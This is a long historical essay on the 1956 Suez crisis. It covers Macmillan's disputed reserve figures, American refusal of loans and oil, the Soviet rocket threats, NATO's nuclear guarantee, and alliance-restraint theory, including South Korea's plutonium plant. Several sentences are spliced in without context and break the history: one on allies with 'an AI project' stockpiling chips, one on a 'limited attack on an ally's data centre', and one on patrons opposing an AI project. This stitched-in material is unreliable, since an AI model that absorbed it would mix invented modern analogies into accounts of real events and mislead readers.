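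According to a well-known story, Macmillan won the argument with a false number. His authorised biographer, Alistair Horne, writes that he told the cabinet the reserves had fallen by £100 million in a week. At $2.80 to the pound, that is $280 million, more than three times the real loss of $85 million. A loss that large would already have taken Britain's reserves below the floor.

Kunz thinks Macmillan deliberately deceived his colleagues. She rejects the possibility that he mixed up pounds and dollars, because he understood finance and would surely have checked such an important figure. He also had little reason to fear discovery. R. A. Butler, a former chancellor, knew enough to question him but had never liked the military plan, and Eden was ill and reluctant to fight him on financial matters.

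Her case has weaknesses. She judges what Macmillan must have known partly from his character, and by her own account he received the $85 million figure on 7 November, the day after the meeting. He had certainly been following the losses before that, since The Spectator (1996) describes him remarking by 30 October that they were accelerating, but he may have had only rough reports. Even an experienced man, if frightened, could also have misstated a loss of nearly 100 million dollars as one of 100 million pounds.

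Macmillan may also never have given the cabinet the figure, which comes from later biographies. Lucas, who used the cabinet minutes, reports Macmillan's warnings about sanctions and the Exchequer but mentions no loss of £100 million, and he calls Macmillan's own memoir of the episode "a convenient revision of history". The supposed loss of $280 million in a week is almost exactly the $279 million that Britain lost in the whole month. Macmillan announced that total in December, and he or someone who heard him tell the story may later have moved it back to the day of the ceasefire. This is a guess, but it would explain why so many writers put a month's losses into a few days.

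Whichever version is true, Macmillan had given his colleagues poor advice for months. According to The Spectator's 1996 article, he told a cabinet meeting on 6 September that he would rather risk a run on sterling than the "slow strangulation" that would follow if Egypt extended its control over Arab oil. Edward Bridges, the senior official at the Treasury, warned him that Britain needed the greatest possible American support. Macmillan agreed that this was "just the trouble", because the Americans were being very difficult.

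### Whether the United States sold sterling

In his memoirs Macmillan wrote that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which held foreign currency for the American government, had joined in dumping pounds. He told Eden much the same, and in 1957 Eden still believed that Washington had encouraged the selling.

The records do not support claims that the American government drove the run on the pound by selling sterling. Kunz found that it held £26 million of sterling at the end of December 1956, only £4 million less than at the end of September. Even if the Federal Reserve had sold all £4 million in the worst weeks, this would have cost Britain about $11 million, compared with the $363 million it lost in October and November. Bank of England and Federal Reserve papers show no heavy sales in New York until 20 and 21 November, two weeks after the ceasefire. Sellers in New York were not necessarily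 American, since anyone could sell pounds there. Lucas also found no evidence that the United States sponsored the run.

Kunz and Lucas describe American refusals to lend to Britain. They do not describe Eisenhower threatening to sell the American government's sterling unless Britain withdrew, as a related story claims. Such a threat would have been fairly weak, because the American holding in September was about £30 million, or $84 million, roughly what the market cost Britain in the first week of November without any official selling. Washington did not need to attack the pound because, as Lucas puts it, the Americans "merely had to refuse to support it".

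Kunz confirms Macmillan's view that the United States would not let Britain borrow from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries short of foreign currency, before Britain accepted a ceasefire. But Macmillan was wrong to think a ceasefire would be enough.

### Four weeks without help

Eden hoped to keep the stretch of canal his troops had captured, from Port Said to El Cap, as a bargaining chip. For a few hours on 7 November, Eisenhower seemed ready to reconcile. He told Eden by telephone that the quarrel was like "a family spat" and agreed that Eden and Mollet should come to Washington. Hoover, who was running the State Department while Dulles was in hospital, feared that the visit would turn the Arabs against the United States. Eisenhower called Eden back and postponed the visit.

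Later that morning Eisenhower and Hoover went to see Dulles. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Secretary Dulles’ Room, Walter Reed Hospital, Washington* (1956) records Dulles's proposal that Eden and Mollet not visit until their troops were out of Egypt. Dulles warned that if the withdrawal took more than a week "the fire will go on burning". Eisenhower agreed to put the condition in a telegram to Eden. According to Lucas, the Americans then had no contact with Eden, apart from one exchange of short letters, before he left for a holiday in Jamaica on 23 November.

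Humphrey told Lord Harcourt, the economic minister at the British embassy, that after the events of the previous ten days Americans would not accept financial aid to Britain or France for a considerable time, unless the Soviet Union made a major move in the Middle East.

On 16 November, the day the month's losses reached $200 million, Macmillan explained his plans to Winthrop Aldrich, the American ambassador in London. He hoped to borrow about $600 million against Britain's American securities, which were worth about $900 million, and would draw another $400–500 million from the IMF. Aldrich (1956), in *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom*, reported that Macmillan did not want to go to Washington himself, because the trip would weaken confidence in sterling. He preferred to wait until the following Monday, when it might be clear that British troops could start to leave as UN troops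 arrived. The State Department authorised Aldrich to say only what it was already telling its other embassies.

Six days later Macmillan wrote to Humphrey. In the telegram, reproduced in The National Archives' *Suez and the United States*, he said that Britain's losses were political in origin and that its basic position was sound. He warned that it would be tragic, and "a major victory for the communists", if the quarrel over Egypt led to economic disaster. Boughton thinks such warnings probably seemed fanciful to Humphrey. Humphrey replied that the United States would help Britain when it was "conforming to rather than defying the United Nations". Even then, he said, drawing more than $561 million from the IMF would be a problem because it might start a run on the IMF.

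Macmillan now faced a deadline of 4 December, when he would have to announce the November losses and admit that Britain's reserves had fallen below $2 billion. In December Britain also owed about $50 million in gold or dollars to the European Payments Union, through which Western European countries settled their trade balances. On the last day of the year it was due to pay about $143 million on its post-war loan from the United States and $38 million on one from Canada. Even if nobody sold another pound, these payments would take some $230 million from the reserves, nearly as much as November's loss.

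### The oil that Washington held back

Britain also faced an oil shortage, which made its dollar shortage worse. The Egyptians had blocked the canal by sinking ships in it, and on 3 November saboteurs in Syria had wrecked three pumping stations on the pipeline from Iraq. Lucas estimates that replacing the lost oil with oil from the Americas would have cost Britain more than $800 million a year, or about $67 million a month, nearly as much as the reserves lost in October.

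Some months earlier, the American government had set up the Middle East Emergency Committee, a group of oil company executives who worked out how to redirect tankers and supplies if the normal routes closed. On 4 November officials met to decide whether to activate it. MacArthur recorded their view that oil was "one of the best cards" they had for changing British and French behaviour. They decided to "play hard-to-get" and wait for the Europeans to ask for help.

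Eisenhower discussed the question with his National Security Council four days later. Robert Anderson, a former deputy defense secretary who had been working with the oil companies, said Europe had about two weeks' supply of crude oil and a month to six weeks' supply of refined products. Even if everything went well, Europe would be 10 to 15 per cent short. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 303d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956), Hoover wanted to start shipments immediately because he thought harsh rationing would make Europeans bitterly anti-American. Humphrey and Charles Wilson, the defense secretary, wanted to wait. Humphrey said the plan should be ready to go when "the gong sounded" and Britain and France complied with the UN.

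Eisenhower held back the plan to supply Europe with oil partly to put pressure on London and Paris, but he had other reasons too. Saudi Arabia had just banned shipments of its oil to Britain and France, and if America made up the shortage, the Arabs would see it as support for the invasion. If they then stopped selling oil to everyone, the plan would collapse, since it relied on 800,000 barrels a day coming from the Middle East around Africa. Eisenhower also thought that Egypt would be harder to bring to a ceasefire if he announced that he was supplying its enemies. He agreed to let foreign tankers carry oil from the Gulf of Mexico to the American east coast, but said he would consider the full plan only when a UN force was operating in Egypt.

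Oil was harder to use against specific countries than money. Eisenhower asked whether the United States could supply oil to the rest of Western Europe and leave out Britain and France. Anderson thought this would be very difficult, because most of the other countries could not receive and store large quantities. Holding back oil therefore hurt allies who had nothing to do with the invasion, whereas Humphrey could single out Britain by refusing it a loan.

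Washington also gave way on oil before Britain announced its withdrawal. On 29 November it instructed Aldrich to tell Lloyd that it would announce its oil decision at noon the next day. In the telegram, quoted in the State Department's *Referral of the Middle East Item to the U.N. General Assembly*, officials said they hoped the news would help Lloyd in his talks with Christian Pineau, the French foreign minister. Lloyd announced the withdrawal three days after the oil decision. But Humphrey waited for that commitment before releasing any money.

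### The bargain of 3 December

Humphrey was on holiday and would not be back in Washington until 3 December, the day before Macmillan had to speak. The cabinet accepted the UN's demand and set 22 December as the deadline for withdrawing every British soldier. Macmillan's representatives then went to see Humphrey to find out what Britain would get in return.

Humphrey began by repeating that he could not support a large IMF loan. He then astonished his visitors by proposing one much larger than they had expected. He proposed that Britain draw $561 million at once and arrange a stand-by credit of another $739 million to use if needed. The total of $1.3 billion was Britain's entire IMF quota. One of the British representatives said that Humphrey wanted to show the world "beyond all doubt" that sterling had support. Humphrey had decided to save the pound, and he understood that a smaller loan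 might fail because speculators would compare it with Britain's recent losses. The package was more than four times what Britain had lost in November.

Macmillan could therefore announce the bad news and the remedy together. He told the Commons he was asking the IMF for help and that an American agency would lend promptly against Britain's securities if he asked. The US Treasury would also recommend that Congress relax the terms of the post-war loan, which could spare Britain about $82 million in interest that year. He raised petrol duty by a shilling a gallon and warned that income tax might have to go up. Harold Wilson, replying for Labour, said Macmillan should have gone to the IMF three weeks earlier.

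IMF rules forbade lending to finance a "large and sustained" flight of capital, which was more or less what Britain was suffering. Per Jacobsson, who had become the IMF's managing director on the day of the bargain, suggested that leads and lags could count as ordinary trade. Boughton thinks he was stretching the point. In the end the staff said openly that the loan would finance a capital outflow, but argued that refusing it might damage the international financial system. The board approved the request on 10 December, with only Egypt abstaining. The next day a Treasury minister told the Commons that Britain had three years to repay the $561 million (Hansard, 1956).

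The new money put the reserves at about $2.5 billion, more than Britain had held before the canal dispute began. Macmillan told the Commons on 18 December that he had not had to promise the IMF anything about taxes, spending or credit in exchange (Hansard, 1956). The United States had set the condition that mattered, a promise to withdraw, and the government had given that promise a week before the IMF's board met.

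Financial pressure explains the withdrawal much better than it explains the ceasefire. By December the fighting was over and the British no longer expected a Soviet attack. Some ministers still wanted to keep British troops in Egypt as part of the UN force, even if it meant another quarrel with the Americans, but Britain could not get enough dollars anywhere else. UN pressure mattered mostly because Humphrey adopted the UN's demand as his own condition. The General Assembly had passed a resolution on 7 November that let British and French troops stay until the UN force was in place, so the UN alone might have allowed Eden more time. The UN force did make it easier for him to withdraw, since he could say he was handing over to it.

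### Why France and Israel were harder to squeeze

Humphrey told the National Security Council on 8 November that the French had come to Washington about three weeks earlier, before the invasion gave the United States a reason to object, and arranged to draw all they could from the IMF. The sum was not enormous. Boughton puts IMF lending to all four countries in the war at $858 million over nine months, of which Britain took $561 million, leaving less than $300 million for France, Israel and Egypt together. An ally with an AI project might take a similar precaution by stockpiling chips.

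The franc was also less vulnerable than sterling. Foreigners could not freely convert it and did not hold it around the world as they did sterling, so France did not have to fear a run like Britain's. But France was fighting beside Britain and under a British commander. When Eden telephoned on 6 November to say that Britain could not withstand the pressure on the pound, the French begged for two more days and got seven hours, from five in the afternoon until midnight. American financial pressure on Britain had therefore stopped the French army as well.

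Israel held out longest. It too had no convertible currency to defend, but it received aid from the American government and money from private American donors. At the hospital on 7 November, Dulles suggested stopping all of this unless Israel withdrew, and taxing any private gifts. He thought the right time to do this was just after an election. Eisenhower preferred to ask Israel to withdraw before threatening it, and wondered whether he would have to impose the same embargo on everyone else in the crisis. Hoover nevertheless threatened Israel with UN sanctions, expulsion from the UN and the loss of all American aid. Ben-Gurion had just told his parliament that Israel would keep what it had won. After a seven-hour cabinet meeting he agreed to withdraw, but only on conditions.

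Ben-Gurion then argued over those conditions for months, and the last Israeli troops left in March 1957, after the United States again threatened sanctions. Humphrey could hurt Britain by doing nothing while the market drained British reserves ahead of a date everyone knew in advance, but to hurt Israel, Eisenhower would have had to cut off money that was already flowing, including private gifts from Americans. He could put that decision off, and Ben-Gurion used the time to bargain.

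## How Washington answered Soviet threats against Britain and France

British and French paratroopers landed in Egypt on the morning of 5 November, and that evening the Soviet Union threatened both countries. Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, wrote to Eden, Mollet, Ben-Gurion and Eisenhower. Washington was already withholding dollars from Britain, and Eisenhower could have added to the pressure by leaving his allies to face Moscow alone, but he did not. However, the explicit American promise to retaliate for an attack on London or Paris came only after the ceasefire.

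### What the letters threatened

Bulganin asked Eden how Britain would have fared if stronger countries with every kind of modern weapon had attacked it. Some countries, he wrote, could have used "rocket techniques" instead of sending ships or aircraft. He then asked how such an attack would differ from what Britain and France were doing to Egypt. He never said that the Soviet Union would fire rockets. The only force he promised was in the Middle East, where his government was "fully determined to crush the aggressors and restore peace in the East", according to the text in Keesing's Record of World Events' *Marshal Bulganin's Messages to President Eisenhower, Sir Anthony Eden, M. Mollet* (1956). He presumably wanted Eden to connect that promise with the passage about rockets.

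A small difference in wording changes the meaning of the Soviet threat. In Keesing's version, Britain and France would have called a rocket attack on themselves barbarous. Maloney quotes a version in which rockets would make them "call off this barbarous action". The "off" is probably a copying error, but it turns a comparison into something close to an ultimatum.

In his letter to Mollet, Bulganin asked what France's position would be if states with "modern and terrible means of destruction" attacked it, though he did not mention rockets by name. He also reproached Mollet, a socialist, for fighting a colonial war. Bulganin was harshest towards Israel, telling Ben-Gurion that it was sowing a hatred that would endanger its existence as a state, and he recalled the Soviet ambassador.

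In *Message from Nicolas Bulganin to Dwight D. Eisenhower on the Suez Crisis*, Bulganin (1956) proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union immediately use their forces together, under a UN decision, to end the attack on Egypt. The United States had a strong navy in the Mediterranean, and the Soviet Union had a strong navy and a powerful air force. Bulganin added that this would not threaten British or French interests, although it would have meant American forces fighting their own allies.

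The Soviet delegation put a matching resolution to the Security Council the same day. It gave the invaders 12 hours to cease fire and three days to withdraw. If they refused, UN members with strong air and naval forces were to send Egypt ships, aircraft, troops and "volunteers".

Blum (1976), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Strategic Deterrence*, counts five Soviet messages in five hours and finds that they contradicted one another. The letters to Eden and Mollet implied that Moscow might act alone, while the proposal to Eisenhower depended on a UN decision, which Britain and France could have vetoed in the Security Council. Maloney writes that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, dictated the letters. Historians disagree about his motives. Some think he wanted influence in the Arab world, while others stress that he had no real military options or that he wanted to distract the West from his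 troubles in Eastern Europe.

### The White House refusal

The letter to Eisenhower reached Washington by telegram at 2:03 p.m., according to the State Department's *Anglo-French Assault On the Canal Zone; the Threat of Soviet Intervention*. Moscow had already given it to the press. Eisenhower met his advisers at five o'clock, and the White House published its answer that day.

The statement called joint military action an "unthinkable suggestion" and an obvious attempt to distract from Hungary, where Soviet troops were crushing the revolt. It said that neither Soviet nor any other forces should enter the Middle East without a UN mandate. If they did, all UN members, "including the United States", would have a duty to oppose them. But it also said that everyone involved should promptly accept the UN resolutions calling for a ceasefire and the withdrawal of foreign troops, which meant that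 Eisenhower was also telling his allies to leave Egypt.

The statement did not promise to defend London or Paris. It answered the letter to Eisenhower, which did not mention rockets, and warned against new forces entering the Middle East.

The United States voted with Britain and France at the UN that day, three days after leading the General Assembly against them. The Security Council refused to put the Soviet resolution on its agenda, by four votes to three with four abstentions. Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador, said the resolution would turn Egypt into "a still larger battlefield".

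### What Washington thought Moscow would do

Eisenhower took the letters seriously because he thought the Soviet leaders might be desperate. At a White House conference on 5 November, according to the record Maloney quotes, he called them "scared and furious" and said that nothing was more dangerous than a dictatorship in that state of mind. He compared their position to Hitler's last days. Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador in Moscow, was calmer. He did not expect the Soviet Union to start a world war deliberately, and thought it might have mentioned nuclear weapons only for dramatic effect.

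American intelligence chiefs met from 9:30 that evening until one in the morning. General Charles Cabell, the deputy director of the CIA, told them that Eisenhower wanted "special watchfulness" from every agency but had not declared a formal alert. The committee approved an estimate of Soviet intentions and revised it the next day, according to the Intelligence Advisory Committee's *Minutes of Meeting Held in IAC Conference Room, Administration Building* (1956).

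The first version, in the CIA's *Current Intelligence Bulletin* (1956) of 6 November, said the letters could be read as a declaration that the Soviet Union would use force, possibly alone. But it called an all-out attack on Britain or France themselves "highly unlikely". It said that isolated attacks on their forces in the Mediterranean were possible and that Moscow would be less reluctant to attack Israel. Soviet troop movements seemed aimed at regaining control of Hungary and gave no sign of preparations for war outside the Soviet bloc.

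The revised estimate, an annex to the CIA's *Central Intelligence Bulletin* (1956) of 7 November, was firmer. It stated that the Soviet Union would "almost certainly not attack" Britain or France at home, mainly because such an attack would make general war practically certain. It added that the Soviet Union might still make small air or submarine attacks on British and French forces in the eastern Mediterranean and would probably send volunteers to the region.

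The analysts thought the Soviet Union could hit Britain. They believed it had a nuclear missile with a range of 800 nautical miles, which could reach Britain from Eastern Europe, though it could not reach Egypt. They expected Moscow to hold back because an attack would lead to a general war, which in 1956 meant a war with the United States. They therefore assumed that the American guarantee of British and French territory still held and that Moscow knew it. This is the best evidence that officials in Washington did not think the quarrel over Egypt had cancelled the guarantee.

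Maloney thinks the CIA paid too little attention to bombers. The Soviet Union had at least 1,300 Tu-4s, which resembled the American B-29, and about 300 Tu-16 jets. American intelligence did not know that some of the Tu-16s in Ukraine stood ready with nuclear weapons. If Maloney is right, Khrushchev could have carried out a nuclear threat without a new missile, and fear of the American response explains more of why he did not.

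### The precautions of 6 November

On 6 November the Joint Chiefs brought Eisenhower a list of measures, 13 by Maloney's count. The measures included raising the alert level of North American air defences, sending two aircraft carriers with nuclear weapons into the mid-Atlantic and deploying anti-submarine forces. Eisenhower approved most of the list. According to the State Department, he turned down a proposal to improve the readiness of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which operated America's long-range nuclear bombers, and put off recalling all service personnel from leave.

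Eisenhower was preparing for a possible world war while avoiding a general alert, the step most likely to alarm Moscow. The Joint Chiefs told their commanders that the Soviet letters might show serious intent and called for special vigilance, but said they did not want "a general alerting". The next day the head of the US Air Force told his commander in Europe to be extremely careful not to alarm other governments.

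Eden tried to use the Soviet danger to regain American sympathy. When he spoke to Eisenhower on 7 November, he stressed the Russian threat and NATO, and said he had information that two Russian planes had attacked British air facilities. Maloney traces the alarm partly to Syrian fighters shooting down a British reconnaissance aircraft. Eisenhower put off Eden's visit to Washington the same day, so the appeal gained Eden little.

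### General Gruenther's warning

Moscow changed its threat after the ceasefire. On 10 November it said that "volunteers" might go to the Middle East because British and French troops had still not left. When a reporter asked Eisenhower about this on 14 November, he answered that the UN, including the United States, would have a duty to oppose any such volunteers. Time's *We Can Only Act Like Men* reported that he also cabled Bohlen to make sure the Kremlin understood that the United States would use arms to resist Soviet troops. The article also reported solid evidence of Soviet air units at three Syrian airfields, whereas a week earlier the CIA had been unable to confirm a report that a hundred Soviet jets were on their way to Syria or Egypt.

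General Alfred Gruenther, the American officer about to retire as NATO's supreme commander in Europe, made the explicit promise about Britain and France when he spoke to the press on 13 November. Time reported that the United States had reassured the two governments through him that it would answer any rocket attack on London and Paris with atomic retaliation. Time's treatment of this as an American message suggests that Washington had approved it, but the magazine did not mention an order from Eisenhower.

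The NATO Council discussed Gruenther's remarks within two days. The chairman complained that some newspapers had made too much of them, although they contained little that was "sensational or novel", according to a private record that NATO (2013) later released. Retaliation was indeed already the basis of NATO's strategy, but not all the member governments were sure it would work. Portugal's representative worried that Moscow might believe it could cripple the West before the West could respond. Belgium's representative disagreed, praised Gruenther's statement and said that if the Soviets were not yet convinced the West would retaliate promptly, NATO had to convince them.

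The American representative then qualified the promise. His government did not question the North Atlantic Treaty's collective defence clause, Article 5, but wanted to decide for itself how to meet any particular threat. He did not want the Council to suggest that every attack would bring atomic retaliation, because the West might be better off not using nuclear weapons in some limited operations. The Council discussed his proposed wording at length but reached no decision. The United States was willing to threaten nuclear war over London and Paris but would not say how it would respond to smaller attacks.

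### Bombers over the Arctic

Maloney argues that Eisenhower also used his nuclear forces to send Moscow a message. The most dramatic move was Operation Road Block, in which 72 B-47 bombers set out towards the Arctic on 29 November. Much of this account comes from military records, but the claim that these moves were meant as a message is largely Maloney's inference.

| Date in 1956 | What the records show | What Maloney infers |
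|---|---|---|
| 6 November | Eisenhower rejects a proposal to improve SAC's readiness | He was saving SAC as a signal |
| 14 November | The Joint Chiefs, with the defense secretary's approval, raise SAC's readiness and send tanker aircraft to northern bases | Eisenhower knew what SAC was preparing |
| 24–25 November | B-52 bombers fly long missions over the Arctic | SAC wanted Soviet listening posts to be paying attention |
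| 29 November | The B-47s leave on Operation Road Block | The flight was an answer to Soviet bomber flights and a nuclear test |
| 8 December | The Joint Chiefs return SAC to normal readiness | Khrushchev had understood the message |

Maloney writes in his introduction that all 72 aircraft carried nuclear weapons, but in a caption he writes that half did. His detailed account supports the caption. One of the two bomber wings, based in New Hampshire, flew unarmed because its weapons store was unfinished. The other, based in Louisiana, sent just over 30 aircraft carrying bombs. Maloney believes that their thermonuclear bombs lacked the cores needed for a nuclear explosion, although a few aircraft may have carried smaller atomic bombs with cores.

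Even that is not quite certain. In its request of 8 November for permission to cross Canada, the Air Force said that 36 of the bombers would carry nuclear components, a term that would normally mean the cores. Maloney concludes that the thermonuclear cores stayed behind, because the rules required a presidential order to load them and he knows of no such order. His conclusion is reasonable, but he deduces it from the rules rather than from a record of what the crews loaded.

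Maloney's claim about signalling is weaker. SAC itself proposed the operation, and its request of 8 November already gave 29–30 November as the planned dates. The plan therefore came before the Soviet nuclear test of 17 November and the flight of more than 20 Soviet bombers over the Arctic on 19–20 November, which Maloney thinks the operation answered. The timing of the Soviet test also weakens his claim, because an intelligence source had reported in October, before the war began, that Khrushchev was planning one.

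Officials at the Air Force and the State Department also wanted to avoid giving "the impression of greatly heightened SAC activity", which suggests that they did not intend the flight as a show of strength. The operation served ordinary military purposes too, giving crews rare practice at flying with heavy weapons and testing how quickly a base could load many bombers at once. The bombers flew north to a point near the Arctic Circle, turned south over Canada and practised attacks on targets in the United States. One crashed in Ontario, killing three of its four crew.

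No known document shows that Eisenhower ordered Road Block. Robert Murphy, whom he had sent to London in July, said he would make sure the president heard about it. Maloney argues that Eisenhower almost certainly knew of the operation because so many senior officials did. Maloney is probably right, but Eisenhower could have known about the exercise without intending it as a message.

There is no direct evidence from the Soviet side either. Maloney found nothing about Road Block in Khrushchev's memoirs, and relies on the absence of further Soviet bomber demonstrations in December. A simpler explanation for that absence is that Britain announced its withdrawal on 3 December. Four days later, Eisenhower's intelligence bulletin reported that the announcement had reduced tension over the canal. Maloney also accepts that Britain and France left because of American displeasure, not Soviet rockets,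 which is hard to reconcile with his suggestion that the last stage of the crisis may have been settled in the Arctic.

The order of 14 November is much better evidence than the flight. It shows that the American military raised the readiness of its nuclear bombers while Washington was still refusing to help Britain financially. Maloney interprets the later flights as a response to Soviet activity directed at the United States, so even if he is right, they are weak evidence of how far Eisenhower would have gone for Britain or France.

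### Defeating the venture, defending the territory

Under Eisenhower, the United States was defeating its allies' venture in Egypt while keeping its guarantee to defend their territory in Europe. Gruenther issued his warning during the four weeks in which Washington refused Britain dollars, and the issue of Time that reported the warning also reported that the American oil plan was still on hold.

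Washington even gave the British and French troops in Egypt some protection. Eisenhower wanted them out, but he would not let Soviet forces drive them out. He acted partly out of self-interest, since a Soviet expedition to Egypt would have given Moscow the regional influence he had feared all along.

But the British cabinet had to decide on a ceasefire a week before Gruenther made his promise. It met the morning after Bulganin's letters, when the White House had said nothing in public about rockets. In its 7 November bulletin, the CIA attributed the quick ceasefire to a "sharp turn toward caution" after the letters. If so, American silence had helped the Soviet threat push Britain toward the ceasefire Washington wanted.

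The CIA probably exaggerated the effect of the Soviet letters. Its analysts judged this by the order of events, and cabinet records show that money, oil and the loss of the official pretext for the landing mattered a great deal. Blum points out that the seaborne landing at Port Said went ahead in the morning even though Moscow had broadcast the letters during the night. Time's *The Threat of War* reported that Western statesmen considered the rocket threat "crude and nasty propaganda" and were more afraid of a limited war in the Middle East. Eisenhower may have benefited from waiting a week to state the guarantee, but nothing indicates that he planned the delay.

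The threat was also probably a bluff, so the guarantee seems less risky than it would have been if Soviet rockets had been ready to fire. The guarantee may itself have made the threat a bluff, since American intelligence expected restraint from Moscow because it expected the United States to fight. Eisenhower never had to choose between risking American cities and breaking his promise, so the episode cannot prove that he would have kept it. He did have a strong reason to keep it. SAC had bomber bases in Britain, and a nuclear attack there could have killed American airmen and destroyed part of the force that protected the United States.

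On land, the Suez operation was clearly separate from NATO's guarantee, because Egypt lay outside the area that the North Atlantic Treaty covered. The separation was less clear at sea, because Article 6, as amended when Greece and Turkey joined, covered members' forces, ships and aircraft in or over the Mediterranean. A Soviet submarine that sank a British ship supporting the landing there would have attacked the operation inside the treaty area.

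This was close to what the CIA considered possible, and neither the White House nor Gruenther said publicly how the United States would respond. The American representative at the NATO Council wanted to leave the response to that kind of case open, and the response to a limited attack on an ally's data centre could be left similarly unclear.

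## When patrons restrain allies and when they back them

If the United States had promised on 5 November to retaliate for any attack on London or Paris, it would have removed one of Eden's reasons for ending the war. The better a patron protects an ally, the less that ally has to fear from a venture the patron dislikes. Glenn Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984) is the best-known account of this problem.

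### Snyder's alliance dilemma

Snyder argued that both firm and weak commitments to an ally carry dangers. An ally assured of help may take more risks and draw its patron into a war, while a weak commitment encourages caution but makes the ally fear abandonment. Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, a study of American allies' nuclear ambitions, adds that a weak commitment may also tempt an adversary to attack or lead a frightened ally to strike first.

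The patron also has to decide whether to be firm or conciliatory towards its rival, and Snyder showed that this choice and the choice of whether to back the ally affect each other. Suppose a patron is negotiating with a rival when its ally starts a venture that the rival fears. If the patron stands by the ally, the rival may conclude that the patron is behind the venture, but if it reassures the rival, the ally may suspect that they are about to make a deal at its expense. When the venture is a weapon, that suspicion gives the ally another reason to finish it.

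Allies can also exploit a patron's fear of entrapment. *Restraining an Ally* (2018) argues that in 2011 and 2012 Israel led Washington to think an Israeli attack on Iran's nuclear programme might be near, partly to gain leverage over the United States. Israel did not attack in those years. An article in War on the Rocks applies Snyder's argument to a later war between Israel and Iran, which the United States joined. It cites Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, as saying that Israel was going to attack and that Washington could join or absorb the retaliation. On that account, the United States was entrapped because Iran would have retaliated against it regardless of what Washington had promised Israel.

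### Pressman's explanation of restraint

Snyder's dilemma explains why patrons hesitate, but not when they manage to stop an ally. In *Leashes or lemmings*, Jeremy Pressman (2002) addressed the second question with a model based on deterrence theory. He argued that to restrain an ally, a patron must have something to give or withhold (capabilities), care enough to use it (interests), and make this clear to the ally (communication). Pressman thought these conditions explained more than relative power, alliance norms or public opinion.

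He tested the theory on three disputes between Britain and the United States. In 1951 Iran nationalised its British-run oil industry, and the British government considered sending troops to seize the refinery at Abadan. The Americans objected, and Britain dropped the idea. In 1954 the Americans wanted to intervene in Indochina to save the French army, but Britain refused to join them. The Americans stayed out, so a weaker ally can sometimes restrain a stronger one.

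Suez was Pressman's third case. In *Warring Friends* (2008), he stressed that a powerful state must mobilise its power before it can restrain an ally, and that the ally's deception can prevent it from doing so in time. In 1956 Eden kept his plans secret, so Washington did not use Britain's need for dollars as leverage until it was too late to prevent the invasion.

Before the invasion, Eisenhower told Eden plainly that he opposed an attack but did not say what he would do to Britain if Eden ignored him. If Eisenhower had warned in writing that he would block loans to Britain, more of Eden's cabinet might have objected to the plan before the fleet sailed.

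This kind of theory can explain almost any result afterwards, because it infers how much the patron cared from whether the ally backed down. Pressman's record of American efforts to restrain Israel is still useful evidence against explanations based on power alone. The United States was far stronger than Israel in all six attempts he examined, but he counted only three successes, in 1973, 1977 and 1991.

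Kwoun (2025) argues in *Friends Against Friends* that a state publicly restrains a close ally, even against a weak adversary that both distrust, when the crisis has become linked to a separate dispute between the allies. This link forms because the crisis may set a precedent or send a signal to others. Suez is one of Kwoun's main cases, and the theory fits Eisenhower's concern for opinion in the Arab states and other new nations. It also suggests that a patron might oppose an AI project it did not find dangerous, if tolerating the project would undermine a policy the patron cared about more.

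### Gerzhoy on threats of abandonment

Pressman mostly studied military operations, whereas a long technology programme gives an ally time to hide, bargain and start again. Gene Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015) examines West Germany's interest in nuclear weapons between 1954 and 1969. Gerzhoy thought that a patron could not stop an ally from building the bomb just by making it feel safe, because an ally in a dangerous region can never be sure that its protector will still be there in twenty years. Many scholars had argued that such reassurance was what prevented allies from building the bomb.

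According to Gerzhoy, the patron must also threaten to abandon the ally militarily if the programme continues, and promise to keep protecting the ally if the programme stops. The threat works only on an ally that depends heavily on the patron for defence. Miller's generally favourable review (2016, *Article Review 50*) repeats Gerzhoy's count that 12 of 27 American clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. West Germany was interested even though it hosted American nuclear weapons and hundreds of thousands of American troops.

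Lanoszka asks how a threat of abandonment can make an ally give up the bomb if fear of abandonment is what makes it want one. Part of the answer may be that an ally starting a programme today may need protection for another five or ten years before it has a usable weapon. If the patron leaves during that period, the ally is worse off than if it had never started. But the threat works only if the ally believes that giving way will keep its protection. If it expects the patron to leave anyway, it has reason to finish the weapon sooner.

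Miller objects that Gerzhoy does not make clear how much reassurance is enough. After President Lyndon Johnson dropped plans for the Multilateral Force, a nuclear force that NATO members would have controlled together, West Germany again became interested in its own nuclear weapons, even though American troops were still there. Lanoszka doubts that military threats are a good tool. He thinks a patron does better to use the ally's economic and technological dependence, since cutting off loans or equipment does not make the ally feel less safe.

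### South Korea's plutonium plant

South Korea fits parts of both arguments. In 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops there. President Park Chung-hee concluded that Washington might abandon him for the sake of its wider strategy and began a secret weapons programme, the 890 Project. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976* (Burr, 2017) traces how American officials discovered it. According to one report, Park had told scientists to build atomic bombs by 1977.

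South Korea was buying a small reprocessing plant from France to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. South Korean officials said it was for research, and in October 1975 their ambassador argued that it was too small to make material for weapons. Robert Ingersoll, the US deputy secretary of state, replied that in a year of continuous operation it could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki. The ambassador conceded that this was "devastating", but later that month his government refused to cancel the contract.

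Two senior State Department officials then proposed that Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, take a tougher approach. In *Korean Reprocessing*, Habib and Lord (1975) wanted to warn Seoul that it would lose $249 million in American credits for a nuclear reactor, and perhaps future nuclear cooperation. They thought Seoul was partly bluffing and that it expected Washington to give way first. They also wanted to say that cancelling the reprocessing plant was very important to the whole relationship, but they ruled out threatening the security relationship at that stage.

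Habib and Lord recognised that American leverage would shrink if South Korea could buy what it needed elsewhere, so Washington had already approached the other suppliers. A French official said France would not object to a cancellation if the French company got its costs back. Canada, which was selling South Korea a reactor, obtained a veto over the reprocessing of its fuel. An American threat to withhold a loan would have been much weaker if France had offered to replace the loan.

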